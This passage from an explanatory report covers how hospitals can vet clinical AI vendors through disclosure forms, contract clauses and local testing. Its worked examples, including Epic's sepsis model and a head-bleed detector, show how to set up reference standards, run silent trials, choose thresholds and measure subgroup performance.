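The best evidence on voluntary disclosure comes from outside healthcare. *Disclosure or Marketing?* (Kuehnert, Johnson and colleagues, 2026) examines a form with 23 open-ended questions that American state and local governments give to companies selling them AI. The study draws on 39 completed forms and interviews with 19 people, nine from vendors and ten from public bodies.

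Officials hoped to use the form to assess risk before buying, while vendors often treated it as marketing or a low-risk obligation. The answers often lacked the detail on design, evaluation and governance that a buyer would need. The coalition of governments behind the form mainly checked whether vendors had filled it in, not whether the answers were accurate. Vendors were reluctant because they faced legal risk and competition, were unsure how readers would interpret their answers, and had no reward for being thorough.

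The vendors interviewed were all small or mid-sized, and none sold clinical tools. Medical device companies are used to producing evidence for regulators, so they may well give a hospital better answers. A hospital can also ask in private, under a confidentiality agreement, whereas many of the government forms went into a public registry that competitors could read. Confidentiality should ease vendors' worry about competition but not about lawsuits. Kuehnert and colleagues recommend treating the document as the start of a conversation, followed by testing or outside evaluation.

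### Why a statement is weaker than a test

A vendor's statement is good evidence only if the vendor would have written something else had the facts been different. Almost any company would claim to have trained its model on "diverse data", so a hospital learns very little from the phrase. A sensitivity figure in an FDA submission deserves more weight, because the company has to show how it got the number and risks legal trouble for making it up.

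A test on the hospital's own scans is stronger still, because the vendor can't choose the cases or leave out a bad result. It also measures how the current version of the model performs on the hospital's patients and scanners, where even an accurately reported vendor figure may not hold.

Testing cannot fully replace vendor documents, because a hospital cannot learn from it whose data trained the model, where the vendor processes the images, or which company supplies the speech recognition behind an automated call. On these matters the hospital has only the vendor's word, but a contract can at least make the vendor pay for false statements.

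### Notice of changes and version history

The Health Sector Coordinating Council published sample contract wording with its April 2026 guide. Contributors included staff of hospitals, insurers and device makers such as Philips and Boston Scientific, so the clauses do not reflect only what hospitals want. The Council warns that the wording is not legal advice.

The guide's clause on updates requires the vendor to send release notes, including any changes to the AI model, at least 30 days before an update. The vendor must first install the update in the hospital's test environment. The hospital can delay or reject an update that fails its checks, and the vendor must help it return to the old version if performance drops. For security patches, the guide suggests about 72 hours' notice.

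A clause requiring advance notice of updates gives the hospital time to run its own cases through the new version before patients depend on it. If the hospital also has a dated list of past versions, it can split its records at each date and see whether missed bleeds became more common after a particular update. This works best if the vendor stamps the version number on every output. A hospital that gets neither notice nor version numbers has to detect changes from the tool's behaviour, which is much harder.

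Vendors have a decent argument against letting hospitals refuse updates. A company that runs one cloud model for hundreds of hospitals would have to keep running old versions for every customer that refused the new one, and an old version may contain the fault that the update fixes. A reasonable compromise would give the hospital notice of every change but let it refuse only changes to the model's behaviour, and only for a limited time. Vendors may also resist providing a version history, with less justification, because it would reveal earlier faults.

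In the US, the FDA authorises predetermined change control plans for some AI devices. These plans describe the changes a vendor may make without a new submission. The guide calls for vendors to comply with any such plan. A hospital should also ask to see the plan, since it shows what kinds of change to expect.

### Logs and outputs

The guide's data clause gives the hospital ownership of inputs, outputs, annotations, feedback and "derived insights". It doesn't cover the processing logs, which record when each scan arrived, whether analysis finished and what went wrong if it didn't. The Poitiers hospital would have needed such logs to explain why 67 scans had no result.

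The termination clause makes the gap worse. It requires the vendor to return the hospital's data, within a suggested 30 days, and then destroy everything it still holds, including logs. This protects privacy, but if the logs do not count as the hospital's data, the vendor will delete them without handing them over. If a patient complains two years later, it may be impossible to establish what the software did. The hospital should ask for a regular export of the logs, perhaps monthly, in a format it can open without the vendor's software.

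The vendor is likely to object that providing logs costs money and that the logs could expose how the system works or contain traces of other customers. It could address most of these concerns by exporting only the arrival time, version, score, alert and any error for each scan.

### The right to test, and subgroup results

Even if a contract gives a hospital access to a test environment, other standard clauses can take away its right to test. The Health Sector Coordinating Council's sample licence forbids the customer to "attempt to extract the AI model". A hospital tests a model by feeding it thousands of scans and recording its answers, but a rival might copy a model the same way, so the clause could be read to forbid testing. The contract should state that testing for safety and accuracy is allowed.

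The sample confidentiality clause is a bigger problem. It lists "performance benchmarks" as confidential information and permits disclosure only to employees and contractors. Read literally, it could stop a hospital from publishing results, as the Poitiers team did, or from warning other hospitals. Yet under the data clause, the same results might be "derived insights" that the hospital owns. The guide says elsewhere that contracts must not restrict hospitals from reporting safety events to regulators, but the sample clause contains no such exception, so the hospital's lawyers have to add it.

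Vendors fear publication because one badly run local test can hurt a product's reputation for years. Giving the vendor a few weeks to comment before the hospital publishes would address the reasonable part of that fear.

The guide also suggests writing accuracy, precision and recall into the service agreement, with penalties for breaches. (Precision is another name for positive predictive value, and recall for sensitivity.) All three need care:

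- Accuracy, the share of all scans that the tool gets right, is nearly useless for a rare condition. The tool in Poitiers was right on 91.6% of scans, but software that never raised an alert would have been right on 85.6%.
- Precision falls when bleeds are less common, so a baseline copied from the vendor's test set could put a tool in breach at a hospital with fewer bleeds, even if the tool had got no worse.
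- Recall is the best choice, but it needs a sample size. If a contract promised 90%, the Poitiers result of 87 bleeds caught out of 98 would look like a breach. With so few bleeds, however, the true figure could be anything from about 81% to 94%.

Small subgroups also give vendors a fair reason to withhold subgroup results. If a test set held 20 bleeds in patients over 85 and the tool caught 17, the sensitivity would be 85%, but the true figure could lie between about 64% and 95%. A hospital can avoid most of this problem by asking for the number of patients, bleeds, and bleeds caught by the tool in each group instead of percentages.

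In other cases the vendor doesn't have the data, as with race in Aidoc's test, or its lawyers don't want to put an unflattering result in writing. Even when a vendor refuses, a record of the request helps an American hospital show reasonable efforts under the civil rights rule.

Under the guide's sample wording, the vendor may not train any model on the hospital's data without written consent that specifies the data, the purpose, the de-identification methods and the period. Vendors value such data highly, so a hospital that is willing and legally able to share it could ask for subgroup results or testing support in exchange.

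### Subcontractors

The guide calls for an inventory of every outside AI service, model and data provider behind a tool, notice when any of them changes, and a right to approve or reject particular subcontractors. A European hospital needs much of this for its data protection impact assessment. The inventory also matters for the accuracy of automated calls, because if the vendor switches to another company's speech recognition, the tool may understand patients better or worse even if the questions stay the same.

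A hospital can realistically ask a vendor for a list of its suppliers and notice when they change, though the vendor may not want competitors to learn whom it buys from. The hospital probably can't get a veto over suppliers unless it is a very large buyer, because a vendor can hardly let one customer reject its cloud supplier.

### Suspension and indemnity

Hospitals are sometimes slow to switch off a tool that they have paid for. A clause allowing suspension without penalty stops the fees, or extends the term, while the hospital investigates a documented safety concern. European hospitals have an added reason to want this clause, since Article 26 will oblige them to suspend a high-risk tool on reasonable suspicion of a risk, whatever the contract says about payment. The vendor will worry that customers might use a vague concern to avoid paying, but requiring a written reason and setting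 a time limit should address this.

An indemnity is a promise by one party to cover the other's losses from certain claims. The Health Sector Coordinating Council recommends that indemnities and limits on liability be mutual. Under mutual terms, the hospital also pays when its own conduct caused the harm, for example when a radiologist ignored an alert. Vendors resist broad indemnities because one missed bleed can cost far more than a year's licence fee, and because they do not control what happens after the alert. A small vendor's indemnity is worth little without insurance, so the Council's guide advises hospitals to check a vendor's finances and cover before they sign.

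The people who understand these risks may not take part in negotiating the contract. In the guide's chart of responsibilities, the legal and procurement teams negotiate it and consult security, compliance, privacy and the tool's "business owner". The chart lists clinical leaders as consulted when the hospital vets the vendor and sets performance measures, but not during contract negotiation. Goerss and colleagues found that European hospitals also sometimes left clinicians out of early procurement, to protect their time. Their interviewees said procurement was hard to reconstruct even for those involved. At a hospital that leaves clinicians out, a vendor's 30-day notice could easily go to an IT inbox and never reach a radiologist.

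### Who answers for harm

A patient may suffer lasting harm if an AI tool misses a head bleed and the scan waits for hours in the normal queue. The patient will usually seek compensation first from the hospital and the doctors, who owed them a duty of care. The hospital's contract with the vendor does not bind the patient, so the vendor's assurances do not cancel the hospital's duty. They can help show that the hospital took reasonable care, though how much they help depends on the country's law and what else the hospital knew. A hospital that relied on a vendor's figure after its own audit had contradicted it would struggle to show reasonable care.

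To recover the money from the vendor, the hospital would need a pattern of misses, a broken promise in the contract, or an indemnity that covers the claim. A single miss doesn't prove a defect, because a tool sold with a sensitivity of 87% misses about one bleed in eight even when it works as described.

*AI vendors, health systems join physicians in liability for clinical AI* (Vaidya, 2026) reports on an issue brief from the American Medical Association (AMA), which represents US doctors. The AMA argues that doctors, developers and the organisations that deploy clinical AI each have distinct responsibilities for preventing harm. It says doctors shouldn't have to protect patients from a tool when much of its development and deployment is beyond their control. The headline overstates the brief's effect, because a professional body's brief cannot make anyone liable. The AMA also has an interest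 in limiting doctors' liability.

Vendors can reply that their instructions tell clinicians to read the full scan, so the software never made the final decision. That is a good answer for a false alarm but a poor one for a missed bleed, because the tool gave no sign of urgency and the harm comes from the wait before a radiologist reads the scan. ONC's HTI-5 rule reduces the burden on developers and relies on customers to demand what they need, but the hospitals and clinicians who objected doubt that they can do the vetting themselves.

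The AMA's principle that responsibility should follow control is sound, and it works well when an error has a single cause. The vendor is responsible for the training data and labels, the hospital for the length of the queue, and the doctor for reading the scan properly. The principle is less helpful when causes combine. A tool might miss a bleed because the vendor never trained it on a certain type of scanner and the hospital, not knowing this, sent it images from one. If the hospital had asked which scanners the training data covered and the vendor had refused to answer, there would be a strong case for placing most of the loss on the vendor. That case would be much weaker if the hospital had never asked.

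## Testing the tool on the hospital's own patients without the vendor's labelling rules

A hospital can check a vendor's claims about a tool by running it on data from the hospital's own past patients and comparing its answers with the correct ones. This requires only black-box access, but deciding which answers are correct is hard because the hospital rarely has the annotation guidelines that the vendor's labellers followed.

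*Multicenter Prospective Validation of an Updated Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (Wong, Currey and colleagues, 2026) reports that health systems commonly adopt tools that predict sepsis without testing them internally. Sepsis is a reaction to infection that damages the body's organs, and delayed treatment leads to more deaths. Much of the published evidence on local testing concerns one sepsis product, made by the health record company Epic Systems, because hundreds of American hospitals use it. The numbers may not apply to other vendors' tools, but the methods and most of the pitfalls do.

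### Fixing the question and choosing the cases

The hospital should start by writing down exactly what it wants the tool to do. For a tool that detects head bleeds, it could ask two questions. Of the adults who have a head scan in our emergency department and turn out to have a bleed that needs action the same day, how many does the tool flag? How many false alarms do radiologists get per shift? Asking only whether the tool detects head bleeds is too vague to test. If a tool recalculates a risk score all day, the hospital must also specify how early a warning has to come to be useful.

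The safest sample of past cases is a consecutive one, meaning every eligible patient over some period, as in the Poitiers study. Pulling 100 scans with a discharge diagnosis of a bleed and adding 100 normal ones saves the people reading the scans a lot of time. But discharge diagnoses probably favour large, obvious bleeds, so the tool's sensitivity will look better than it is. And because half of this sample has a bleed, the positive predictive value will look far too high.

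A tool with 90% sensitivity and 90% specificity, applied to 1,000 patients in each of two settings, shows how much the patient mix matters.

| | 20% have the condition | 2% have the condition |
|---|---|---|
| Patients with the condition | 200 | 20 |
| Of these, flagged | 180 | 18 |
| Patients without the condition | 800 | 980 |
| Of these, flagged | 80 | 98 |
| Positive predictive value | 180 of 260, or 69% | 18 of 116, or 16% |

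The general formula is:

positive predictive value = (sensitivity × prevalence) ÷ (sensitivity × prevalence + (1 − specificity) × (1 − prevalence))

Prevalence is the share of patients who have the condition. A hospital that tested the tool on an artificial mix of patients can put its real prevalence into this formula and get a usable estimate.

Prevalence also determines how many scans the hospital has to read for the test. To collect 100 bleeds, it needs about 700 consecutive scans at the Poitiers rate of 14.4%, but 5,000 at a rate of 2%. Even 100 bleeds leave the overall sensitivity uncertain by several points either way, and measuring sensitivity within individual patient groups takes more.

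The sample should leave out scans the hospital has supplied to the vendor, since a model tends to do better on cases it was trained on. A hospital that has shared data may need the vendor to identify which scans it used for training.

### Writing rules to replace the vendor's

Annotation guidelines tell labellers how to handle doubtful cases. For head bleeds, they would specify whether a weeks-old collection of blood counts as a bleed, how to label a bright speck that could be blood or calcium, and whether the labellers saw only the scan or also the patient's later scans and notes.

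Without the vendor's rules, the hospital has to write its own. This is a limited handicap, because the hospital wants to know whether the tool finds the bleeds its own doctors would act on, and the vendor may have written its rules to answer a different question. Clinicians should write the rules before anyone sees the tool's output, try them on a few dozen scans, and reword any that two readers interpret differently.

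Without the vendor's labelling rules, the hospital can't cleanly compare its results with the vendor's figures. Suppose 1,000 scans include 100 fresh bleeds and 20 old collections of blood, and the tool flags 90 of the fresh bleeds and 6 of the old ones. Its sensitivity is 90% if the hospital counts only fresh bleeds, but 80% (96 of 120) if it counts both. A clinician could defend either rule, because old blood is rarely as urgent but may still need surgery. If the vendor counted only fresh bleeds and advertised 90%, a hospital that counted both would report a ten-point shortfall due entirely to the difference in definition.

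The hospital can limit this problem by having its readers label doubtful findings separately. With very little extra work, it can then calculate the tool's accuracy twice, counting those cases first as positive and then as negative. If either result matches the vendor's figure, different labelling rules are a likely explanation for the gap. If neither is close to it, the hospital should examine its patients, its scanners and the tool itself more carefully.

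Individual disagreements between the tool and the readers can also give clues about the vendor's labels. If a tool flags 90% of fresh bleeds and 30% of old ones, the vendor's labellers may not have counted old blood. But the pattern would look the same if they did count it and the training data held few examples, or if old blood, which looks darker on CT, is harder for the model to detect. The hospital can't tell from the outputs which explanation is right. It does learn not to rely on the tool for old blood, and it can ask the vendor whether its labellers counted old collections as positive. A vendor may well answer that even if it refuses to share the whole labelling guideline.

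Some disagreements will turn out to be the readers' mistakes, such as a small bleed that the tool flagged and both radiologists overlooked. If the hospital corrects the reference standard for these cases and scores the tool again, the new score will be biased in the tool's favour, because a review limited to disagreements never finds the cases where the tool and the readers made the same mistake. The hospital should report the original score and give the corrected one separately.

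### Two readers and a tie-breaker

Because radiologists miss some bleeds, one person's reading is a weak reference standard. In double reading, two people read every case without seeing the tool's answer or each other's. A third reader, usually a more senior one, then settles the cases on which they disagree (adjudication). All three should see more than the tool saw, including follow-up scans and surgical findings, because the aim is to establish what the patient had.

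The hospital should also report how often the two readers agreed. Suppose they read 500 scans. Both see a bleed in 40, neither sees one in 440, and they differ on 20 (12 one way and 8 the other). They agree on 96% of scans, but because most scans are clearly normal, they would still agree on 82% if each had given out the same number of positive verdicts at random. Cohen's kappa corrects for this by dividing the agreement beyond chance by the maximum possible agreement beyond chance. Here that is (96 − 82) ÷ (100 − 82), or about 0.78. A kappa of 1 is perfect agreement and 0 is no better than chance.

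At least one of the two readers saw a bleed in 60 of these scans, and they disagreed on a third of those 60. When the right answer is this uncertain, a difference of two or three percentage points between two products means very little. A low kappa is usually a reason to rewrite the labelling rules before scoring anything.

Having two clinicians review each of 200,000 hospital stays is impractical, so sepsis researchers use a computer rule that searches the records for signs of sepsis, which clinicians can check on a sample. In *Performance of a Sepsis Prediction Model Across Different Sepsis Definitions*, Dutta, McMurry and colleagues (2026) checked their rule against 35 randomly chosen records, which is enough to catch a badly broken query but not to measure its error rate. Wong, Currey and colleagues acknowledge that such automated labels do not always match doctors' review of the notes.

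### The cases that nobody flagged

The test that takes the least work is to check only the cases the tool flagged, because radiologists open those scans anyway. In Poitiers, this method would have given the correct positive predictive value but found none of the 11 missed bleeds. Sensitivity calculated from these cases alone would be 87 out of 87, or 100%, as it would be for any tool that flagged at least one bleed.

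To fix this, the hospital could double-read a random one in five of the unflagged scans instead of all of them, and multiply the number of misses by five. In Poitiers, that would mean reading about 110 of the 549 unflagged scans and finding, on average, two missed bleeds. Multiplying by five gives ten misses and a sensitivity of about 90%, close to the true 88.8%. But the sample could also contain five misses, which would give 78%, and about one time in twelve it would contain none. Sampling saves work but gives only a rough estimate, and it needs a large number of unflagged scans.

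The hospital also needs a rule for counting cases with no result. Epic advises hospitals to disregard scores from a patient's first hour if no blood count is available, because they are unreliable. When Wong, Currey and colleagues followed this advice at the University of Michigan, they had to exclude 30.1% of the patients with sepsis. Their threshold caught 60% of the rest. If the excluded patients count as missed, the figure falls to about 42% (calculated from their numbers). Both figures are legitimate, but the lower one is closer to what an emergency doctor would experience.

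### The Epic sepsis model

The best-known local test of a vendor's tool was Michigan's test of Epic's first sepsis model, a fairly simple statistical formula released in 2018 that scored each patient every 15 minutes. Epic reported an AUC of 0.76 to 0.83. In *External Validation of a Widely Implemented Proprietary Sepsis Prediction Model* (2021), Wong, Otles and colleagues applied the model to 38,455 hospital stays by 27,697 adults between December 2018 and October 2019. They counted a patient as having sepsis if the record met public health surveillance criteria or had a billing code for sepsis backed by physical signs within a few hours.

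By that standard, 2,552 stays (7%) involved sepsis, and the model's AUC was 0.63. At an alert threshold within Epic's recommended range, it flagged 18% of all stays but missed 1,709 (67%) of the patients with sepsis. Only 12% of the flagged patients had sepsis.

The model caught 183 patients with sepsis who had not received antibiotics in time, the group an early warning might have helped. It flagged about 38 stays in total for every such patient it caught. The 183 were 7% of all 2,552 patients with sepsis. Some press coverage wrongly reported that the model had found only 7% of the patients whom clinicians missed.

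Karandeep Singh, one of the researchers, attributed the gap mainly to how Epic defined sepsis. In the University of Michigan's *Popular sepsis prediction tool less accurate than claimed*, he explains that Epic labelled its training cases using billing codes, which hospitals apply inconsistently, and dated the start of sepsis to when a clinician acted, for example by ordering antibiotics. The model therefore learned to predict which cases clinicians would recognise, and when. Singh thought the definition was imprecise and not the one that mattered to hospitals or patients, but he did not accuse Epic of miscalculating.

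According to Fierce Healthcare's *Epic's widely used sepsis prediction model falls short among Michigan Medicine patients*, Epic replied at the time that the researchers had skipped the tuning that should come before use and had picked a low threshold suited to a rapid response team. As Epic said, a higher threshold would have meant fewer false alarms for ward doctors and nurses, but it would also have missed more than 67% of the patients with sepsis, and the AUC of 0.63 does not depend on any threshold. Jercich's *Research suggests Epic Sepsis Model is lacking in predictive power* quotes a better point from Epic's statement, that the 183 patients might otherwise have been missed.

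When Epic replaced the model, it told Becker's Hospital Review (*Epic overhauls sepsis algorithm*) that sepsis has no single accepted definition and that the new version used the international consensus definition, Sepsis-3. Epic said Sepsis-3 did not exist when it developed the first model. Sepsis-3 dates from 2016, two years before the first model's release, so Epic could have tested the model against it before selling it widely.

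Later work on the first version strengthened Singh's explanation. The University of Michigan's *Widely used AI tool for early sepsis detection may be cribbing doctors' suspicions* (2024) describes a test on 77,000 hospitalised adults. When researchers used scores from the whole hospital stay, a patient with sepsis outscored a patient without it 87% of the time. The figure fell to 62% when they used only scores from before the patient met the criteria for sepsis, and to 53%, barely better than chance, when they used only scores from before a doctor had ordered a blood culture. The model seems to have relied on signs that doctors already suspected sepsis.

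Results also varied by hospital. The University of Michigan's *Epic sepsis model's ability to predict depends on hospital factors* reports that, in a study of nine networked hospitals, the first version of the model did worse where sepsis, cancer and multiple illnesses were more common. *External validation of the Epic sepsis predictive model* (Ostermayer, Braunheim and colleagues, 2024) tested it in two county emergency departments, and Wong, Currey and colleagues list that study among those that found it performed poorly. Yet more than 100 organisations were still using the first version in August 2025.

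The second version, released in 2022, is a more complex model built from many decision trees, and each hospital can retrain it on its own patients. Wong, Currey and colleagues ran both versions on 227,091 patient visits at four US health systems. The new model had a higher AUC at every site, ranging from 0.82 to 0.92, compared with 0.65 to 0.84 for the old one. The new model also did better when they counted only scores from before doctors showed any suspicion of sepsis.

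### One tool, three definitions of sepsis

Dutta and colleagues tested the second version at Mass General Brigham, a group of nine hospitals in the north-eastern US. The hospitals had retrained the model on about 250,000 of their own earlier patient visits, labelled using Sepsis-3, so they knew both the training data and the labelling rule. The researchers then scored the model on 198,494 later visits, using three definitions of sepsis that American hospitals already use.

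| Definition | Main use | Visits with sepsis | AUC | Positive predictive value | Median warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Sepsis-3 | Clinical research | 2.9% | 0.89 | 11.4% | 3.4 hours |
| SEP-1 | Hospital quality reporting | 1.2% | 0.94 | 6.8% | 4.5 hours |
| Adult Sepsis Event | Public health surveillance | 2.0% | 0.85 | 5.9% | 1.4 hours |

Every row uses the same patients, scores and model, but a different definition of sepsis. The definitions require different signs, so they identify different patients, and they place the start of sepsis at different times. Dutta and colleagues conclude that performance was highest for Sepsis-3, which is true of positive predictive value but not of AUC. A vendor could truthfully advertise an AUC of 0.94 while a hospital using another official definition measured 0.85.

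Two teams could both use the vendor's definition of sepsis and still label some patients differently. In *Patient Versus Prediction-Level Evaluation of a Dynamic Clinical Prediction Model of Sepsis*, a 2026 preprint from the Tufts hospitals near Boston, Tuttle, Maas and colleagues used Sepsis-3, as Wong, Currey and colleagues had. But they identified organ trouble with a short bedside score, while Wong, Currey and colleagues used the longer one that includes laboratory results. A hospital that asks for annotation guidelines should therefore ask for the exact rule.

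Tuttle and colleagues also showed that the counting method matters as much as the labels. Their main comparison used 31,951 hospital stays and Epic's model as supplied, without local retraining. They first evaluated it in the usual way, once per stay. For patients who developed sepsis, they took the highest score in the eight hours before it began, and for everyone else, the highest score from the whole stay. The AUC was 0.86, and 14.5% of flagged patients had sepsis.

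They then scored the tool roughly as a doctor would see it. For each hour of the stay, they took the highest score from the previous two hours and checked whether sepsis followed within the next eight. The AUC fell to 0.62 and the positive predictive value to 4%, or about 24 false alerts for each correct one. When they simulated silencing further alerts for eight hours after each one, as many hospitals do, the AUC dropped to 0.53 because early false alarms silenced later correct ones.

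Other teams got better results from repeated predictions. Dutta and colleagues report 0.84 with an eight-hour window, and Wong, Currey and colleagues report 0.75 to 0.85 with a twelve-hour one. Both teams used retrained versions. Tuttle and colleagues also averaged the results hour by hour, so the higher rate of sepsis soon after arrival could not raise the model's score, which may explain part of the gap. The 0.62 is probably on the low side, but a hospital should still ask any vendor of a repeating alert whether its figures are per patient or per alert.

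### Running the tool silently

Old records can't show how a tool behaves with live data. A blood test result may be stored with the time the nurse took the blood rather than the later time the result reached the computer, so a test on stored records can give the model information it would not have had in real use. After testing on past cases, the hospital should run a silent trial, in which the tool processes patients' data as they arrive but the people treating them don't see its output. *A scoping review of silent trials for medical artificial intelligence* notes that this stage has had less attention than algorithm development or formal clinical studies. *The silent trial* (Kwong, Erdman and colleagues, 2022) presents it as the bridge between the laboratory and the bedside.

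A silent trial shows how many alerts staff would get on a normal day, how many scans fail to process, and how early the warnings come. *Evaluation and Monitoring* (2026), a textbook chapter, notes that the results of a silent trial sometimes differ substantially from those of the earlier test on stored data. The trial at Mass General Brigham lasted about five and a half months and the one at Tufts eleven weeks. A trial of a head-bleed tool has to run long enough to include enough bleeds. A department that scans 20 adults a day, a tenth of them with bleeds, would see 100 bleeds in 50 days.

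Testing the tool silently also protects the reference standard. Under Sepsis-3, a patient counts as having a suspected infection when doctors order cultures and antibiotics. Once alerts are live, a doctor may order both because of an alert, and the patient may then meet the definition, which makes the alert look correct. Wong, Currey and colleagues began collecting data after their four sites had switched the new model on. They acknowledge this risk but argue that it was small, because recorded sepsis rates did not rise and an older alert was already in place. They would have preferred to test both versions silently, but the hospitals already depended on the alerts for patient care. The best time for a silent trial is therefore before the tool first goes live.

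The hospital needs the vendor to switch off notifications but still save every output, and the two should agree beforehand who pays for the licence during the trial. The hospital also needs a rule for what to do when the hidden output flags a bleed that the treating doctors have not noticed. A daily review of the flags by someone outside the clinical team would protect patients, though the trial would then not be completely silent.

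Melissa McCradden of Adelaide University leads CANAIRI, an international project that is writing guidance for silent trials. She would like hospitals to be required to run a silent trial before they adopt an AI tool, according to the university's *Calls for global guidelines for safer AI use in medicine*.

### Choosing the threshold

The vendor fixes the threshold in many head-bleed products, so the hospital must accept the resulting balance of misses and false alarms or reject the product. When a tool outputs a score, the hospital chooses the threshold, and copying another hospital's is risky. Wong, Currey and colleagues looked for the score at which the second Epic model would catch 60% of patients with sepsis at each site.

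| Site | Score needed | Specificity | Positive predictive value |
|---|---|---|---|
| University of Michigan | 14 | 83% | 13% |
| Oregon Health & Science University | 29 | 88% | 26% |
| Emory Healthcare | 37 | 94% | 25% |
| MetroHealth | 35 | 96% | 20% |

Tuttle and colleagues report that Epic recommended a threshold of 25 for a first evaluation. That threshold would have caught fewer than 60% of the patients at Michigan and more than 60% at the other three sites. Each site had retrained the model on its own patients, so a score of 30 did not mean the same thing in Atlanta as at Michigan.

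Choosing a threshold means deciding how many false alarms a correct one is worth. Dutta and colleagues used decision curve analysis, which includes this judgement in a calculation of net benefit. At a threshold of 9, their model flagged about 212 of every 1,000 visits. About 24 of those patients had sepsis and 188 did not, and the model missed another 5 who did. If the clinical team would accept ten unnecessary assessments to find one patient with sepsis, each false alarm counts as a tenth of a correct one, and the net benefit is 24 − 18.8, or about 5 per 1,000 visits. If the team would accept only five, the net benefit is 24 − 37.6, which is negative, and the hospital would do better without the alerts. The break-even point is just under eight unnecessary assessments per patient found.

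The sum treats every correct alert as equally useful, which favours the tool. In the Michigan test of the first model, most of the sepsis patients the model flagged had received antibiotics in time anyway. A stricter calculation would count only the patients whose treatment the alert could have brought forward.

Different wards may need different thresholds. For patients admitted through the emergency department, Dutta and colleagues found that a threshold of 18 gave the best balance, though it flagged more than a third of them. The hospital should also choose the threshold on one batch of patients and measure its accuracy on another, because a threshold will look better on the patients it was tuned to than on new ones.

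### Making the decision

Clinicians and managers should agree on what would count as failure before they see any results, since a team that has spent six months installing a tool will tend to find reasons to keep it. For a head-bleed tool, they might require a minimum sensitivity, a maximum number of false alarms per shift, and a limit on scans without a result. They should also compare the tool with current practice. Even a very accurate tool adds little if radiologists already open every emergency head scan within ten minutes, but a less accurate one might help a hospital where scans wait for hours overnight.

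If the tool performs poorly, the hospital can limit it to the patients it works well for, such as those in the emergency department. Dutta and colleagues found that the second Epic model was much better at ranking patients by risk there (AUC 0.90) than in intensive care (0.76), where nearly everyone is very ill. The hospital can also ask the vendor for a lower price, a different threshold or an explanation.

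### Whether testing the outputs is enough

Casper and colleagues (2024) argue that black-box access is not enough for a rigorous audit. An auditor who can only submit inputs and see outputs learns very little about cases nobody thought to try, and explanations inferred from outputs can be wrong. Casper and colleagues want auditors to be able to examine the model itself, the training data, the documentation and the developer's own evaluations. They were writing about audits of AI systems in general, not about a hospital's purchasing decisions.

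London (2019) argues that medicine has never required doctors to understand how a treatment works. Doctors prescribed aspirin for decades before anyone knew how it worked, and it is still uncertain how lithium steadies mood. Good evidence that the drugs worked was enough, and confident theories about mechanisms have often turned out to be false. On this view, a hospital should require careful proof that a tool is accurate for a specific task and worry less about how it reaches its answers. *Artificial intelligence in context* (McCradden, London and colleagues, 2025) makes the case for silent trials.

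The Epic episode partly supports both sides. Researchers found the first model's weakness by comparing its scores with patient records, without studying its formula. Epic said at the time that the full formula was available to its customers' administrators, so access to the model had not been enough to warn hundreds of hospitals. But the explanation for the weakness came from knowing how Epic had labelled its training cases, which is among the information that Casper and colleagues want auditors to have.

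Several hospital groups have tested Epic's second model using only its scores and patient records, although it is far harder to interpret than the first. An editorial published with the 2021 study had warned that more complex models might create "insurmountable barriers" to local testing, Fierce Healthcare reported. Most of the groups that tested the second model were large academic centres with their own data scientists, so a small hospital might still face such barriers.

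Most AI tools have not met the standard applied to drugs. Regulators usually expect trials showing that patients do better on a new drug, whereas nearly all the studies of Epic's model measure how well it ranks or flags patients. Dutta and colleagues know of only one study that suggests the model improves outcomes. It reported 44% lower odds of death from sepsis after a hospital introduced alerts, but it compared periods before and after the change and identified patients by billing codes. Closer attention to sepsis could have added milder cases to the later group and made survival look better. Vendors can also replace a model overnight, whereas a drug stays the same from year to year.

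Output testing can show a hospital whether a tool works on its ordinary patients, and on that point London has the stronger argument. It is poor at finding rare failures. If a tool misses a type of bleed that makes up one in 500 bleeds, a test with 100 bleeds has less than a one in five chance of including even one. Here a description of the training data and the labelling rules would help more than the weights, because a hospital could deliberately collect and test the missing cases if it knew that the vendor had no scans from the hospital's make of scanner, or had left out old blood.

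## Measuring performance by patient group

Overall sensitivity is an average, so a tool that does well in a local test can still miss a larger share of bleeds in some patient groups than in others. Suppose a tool catches 92% of bleeds in people under 80 and 78% in people 80 and over, who have a third of all bleeds. The hospital's test will then show a respectable overall sensitivity of 87%.

A hospital can check whether a tool works worse for some groups of its patients, because it holds the tool's outputs, the diagnoses and at least some demographic records. It can rarely tell whether unrepresentative training data caused the gap, because the vendor holds those data and several other faults would have the same effect. The hospital can act without knowing why the gap exists, since a patient whose bleed the tool fails to flag waits just as long whatever the cause.

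### Choosing the groups and the measures

The hospital should list the groups it will compare before anyone sees the results. Age and sex are the easiest to compare. Ethnicity, language and clinical groups, such as patients on blood thinners or with earlier brain surgery, also matter. American hospitals also need to cover the characteristics protected by the federal civil rights rule.

Measuring performance by ethnicity is still useful when a vendor says its tool does not use ethnicity, because other inputs can carry much of the same information. *Eliminating Algorithmic Racial Bias in Clinical Decision Support Algorithms* reports that researchers at the US Veterans Health Administration found racial bias in predictive models that had no race or ethnicity variable.

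The hospital should compare groups on sensitivity, the false alarm rate (the share of patients without the condition whom the tool flags) and, if the tool gives a score, calibration. It should also count the patients in each group who got no result, because leaving them out can make a tool look fairer than it is if it fails more often on one group's scans. *Evaluating the Performance and Potential Bias of Predictive Models* covers two AI models that look for a heart disease on ultrasound. Neither could score every patient, so the researchers ran an extra analysis that gave the unscored patients a score of zero.

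The measures can give conflicting results. In this invented example, a tool estimates every patient's risk as either 20% or 60% and flags those at 60%.

| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Patients scored at 60% | 500 | 200 |
| Patients scored at 20% | 500 | 800 |
| Patients with the condition | 400 | 280 |
| Of these, flagged | 300 (75%) | 120 (43%) |
| Patients without the condition | 600 | 720 |
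| Of these, flagged | 200 (33%) | 80 (11%) |

A tool can be perfectly calibrated in two patient groups and still miss more than half of the true cases in one of them. Suppose that in both groups, 60% of the patients the tool scores at 60% have the condition, and 20% of the patients it scores at 20% do. If the condition is less common in Group B, fewer patients there get a high score, so the tool misses a larger share of the true cases. When a condition is more common in one group than in another, an imperfect tool cannot be well calibrated in both and also have equal sensitivity and equal false alarm rates.

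*Assessing the effect of race on machine learning models predicting hospital admissions* describes a model that predicts which emergency patients the hospital will admit. Its calibration was generally good across racial groups, but it identified 65% of admissions among White patients, 54% among Black patients and 49% among Hispanic patients. Adding race as an input lowered the shares for Black and Hispanic patients to 43% and 39%, while the overall AUC stayed at 0.84.

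The hospital therefore has to decide which measure matters most for the tool's job. For detecting head bleeds, it is probably sensitivity, because a scan with a missed bleed waits in the queue. If the hospital uses a score to allocate limited places in a care programme, calibration matters more, because two patients with the same score should be about equally ill.

### How many patients it takes

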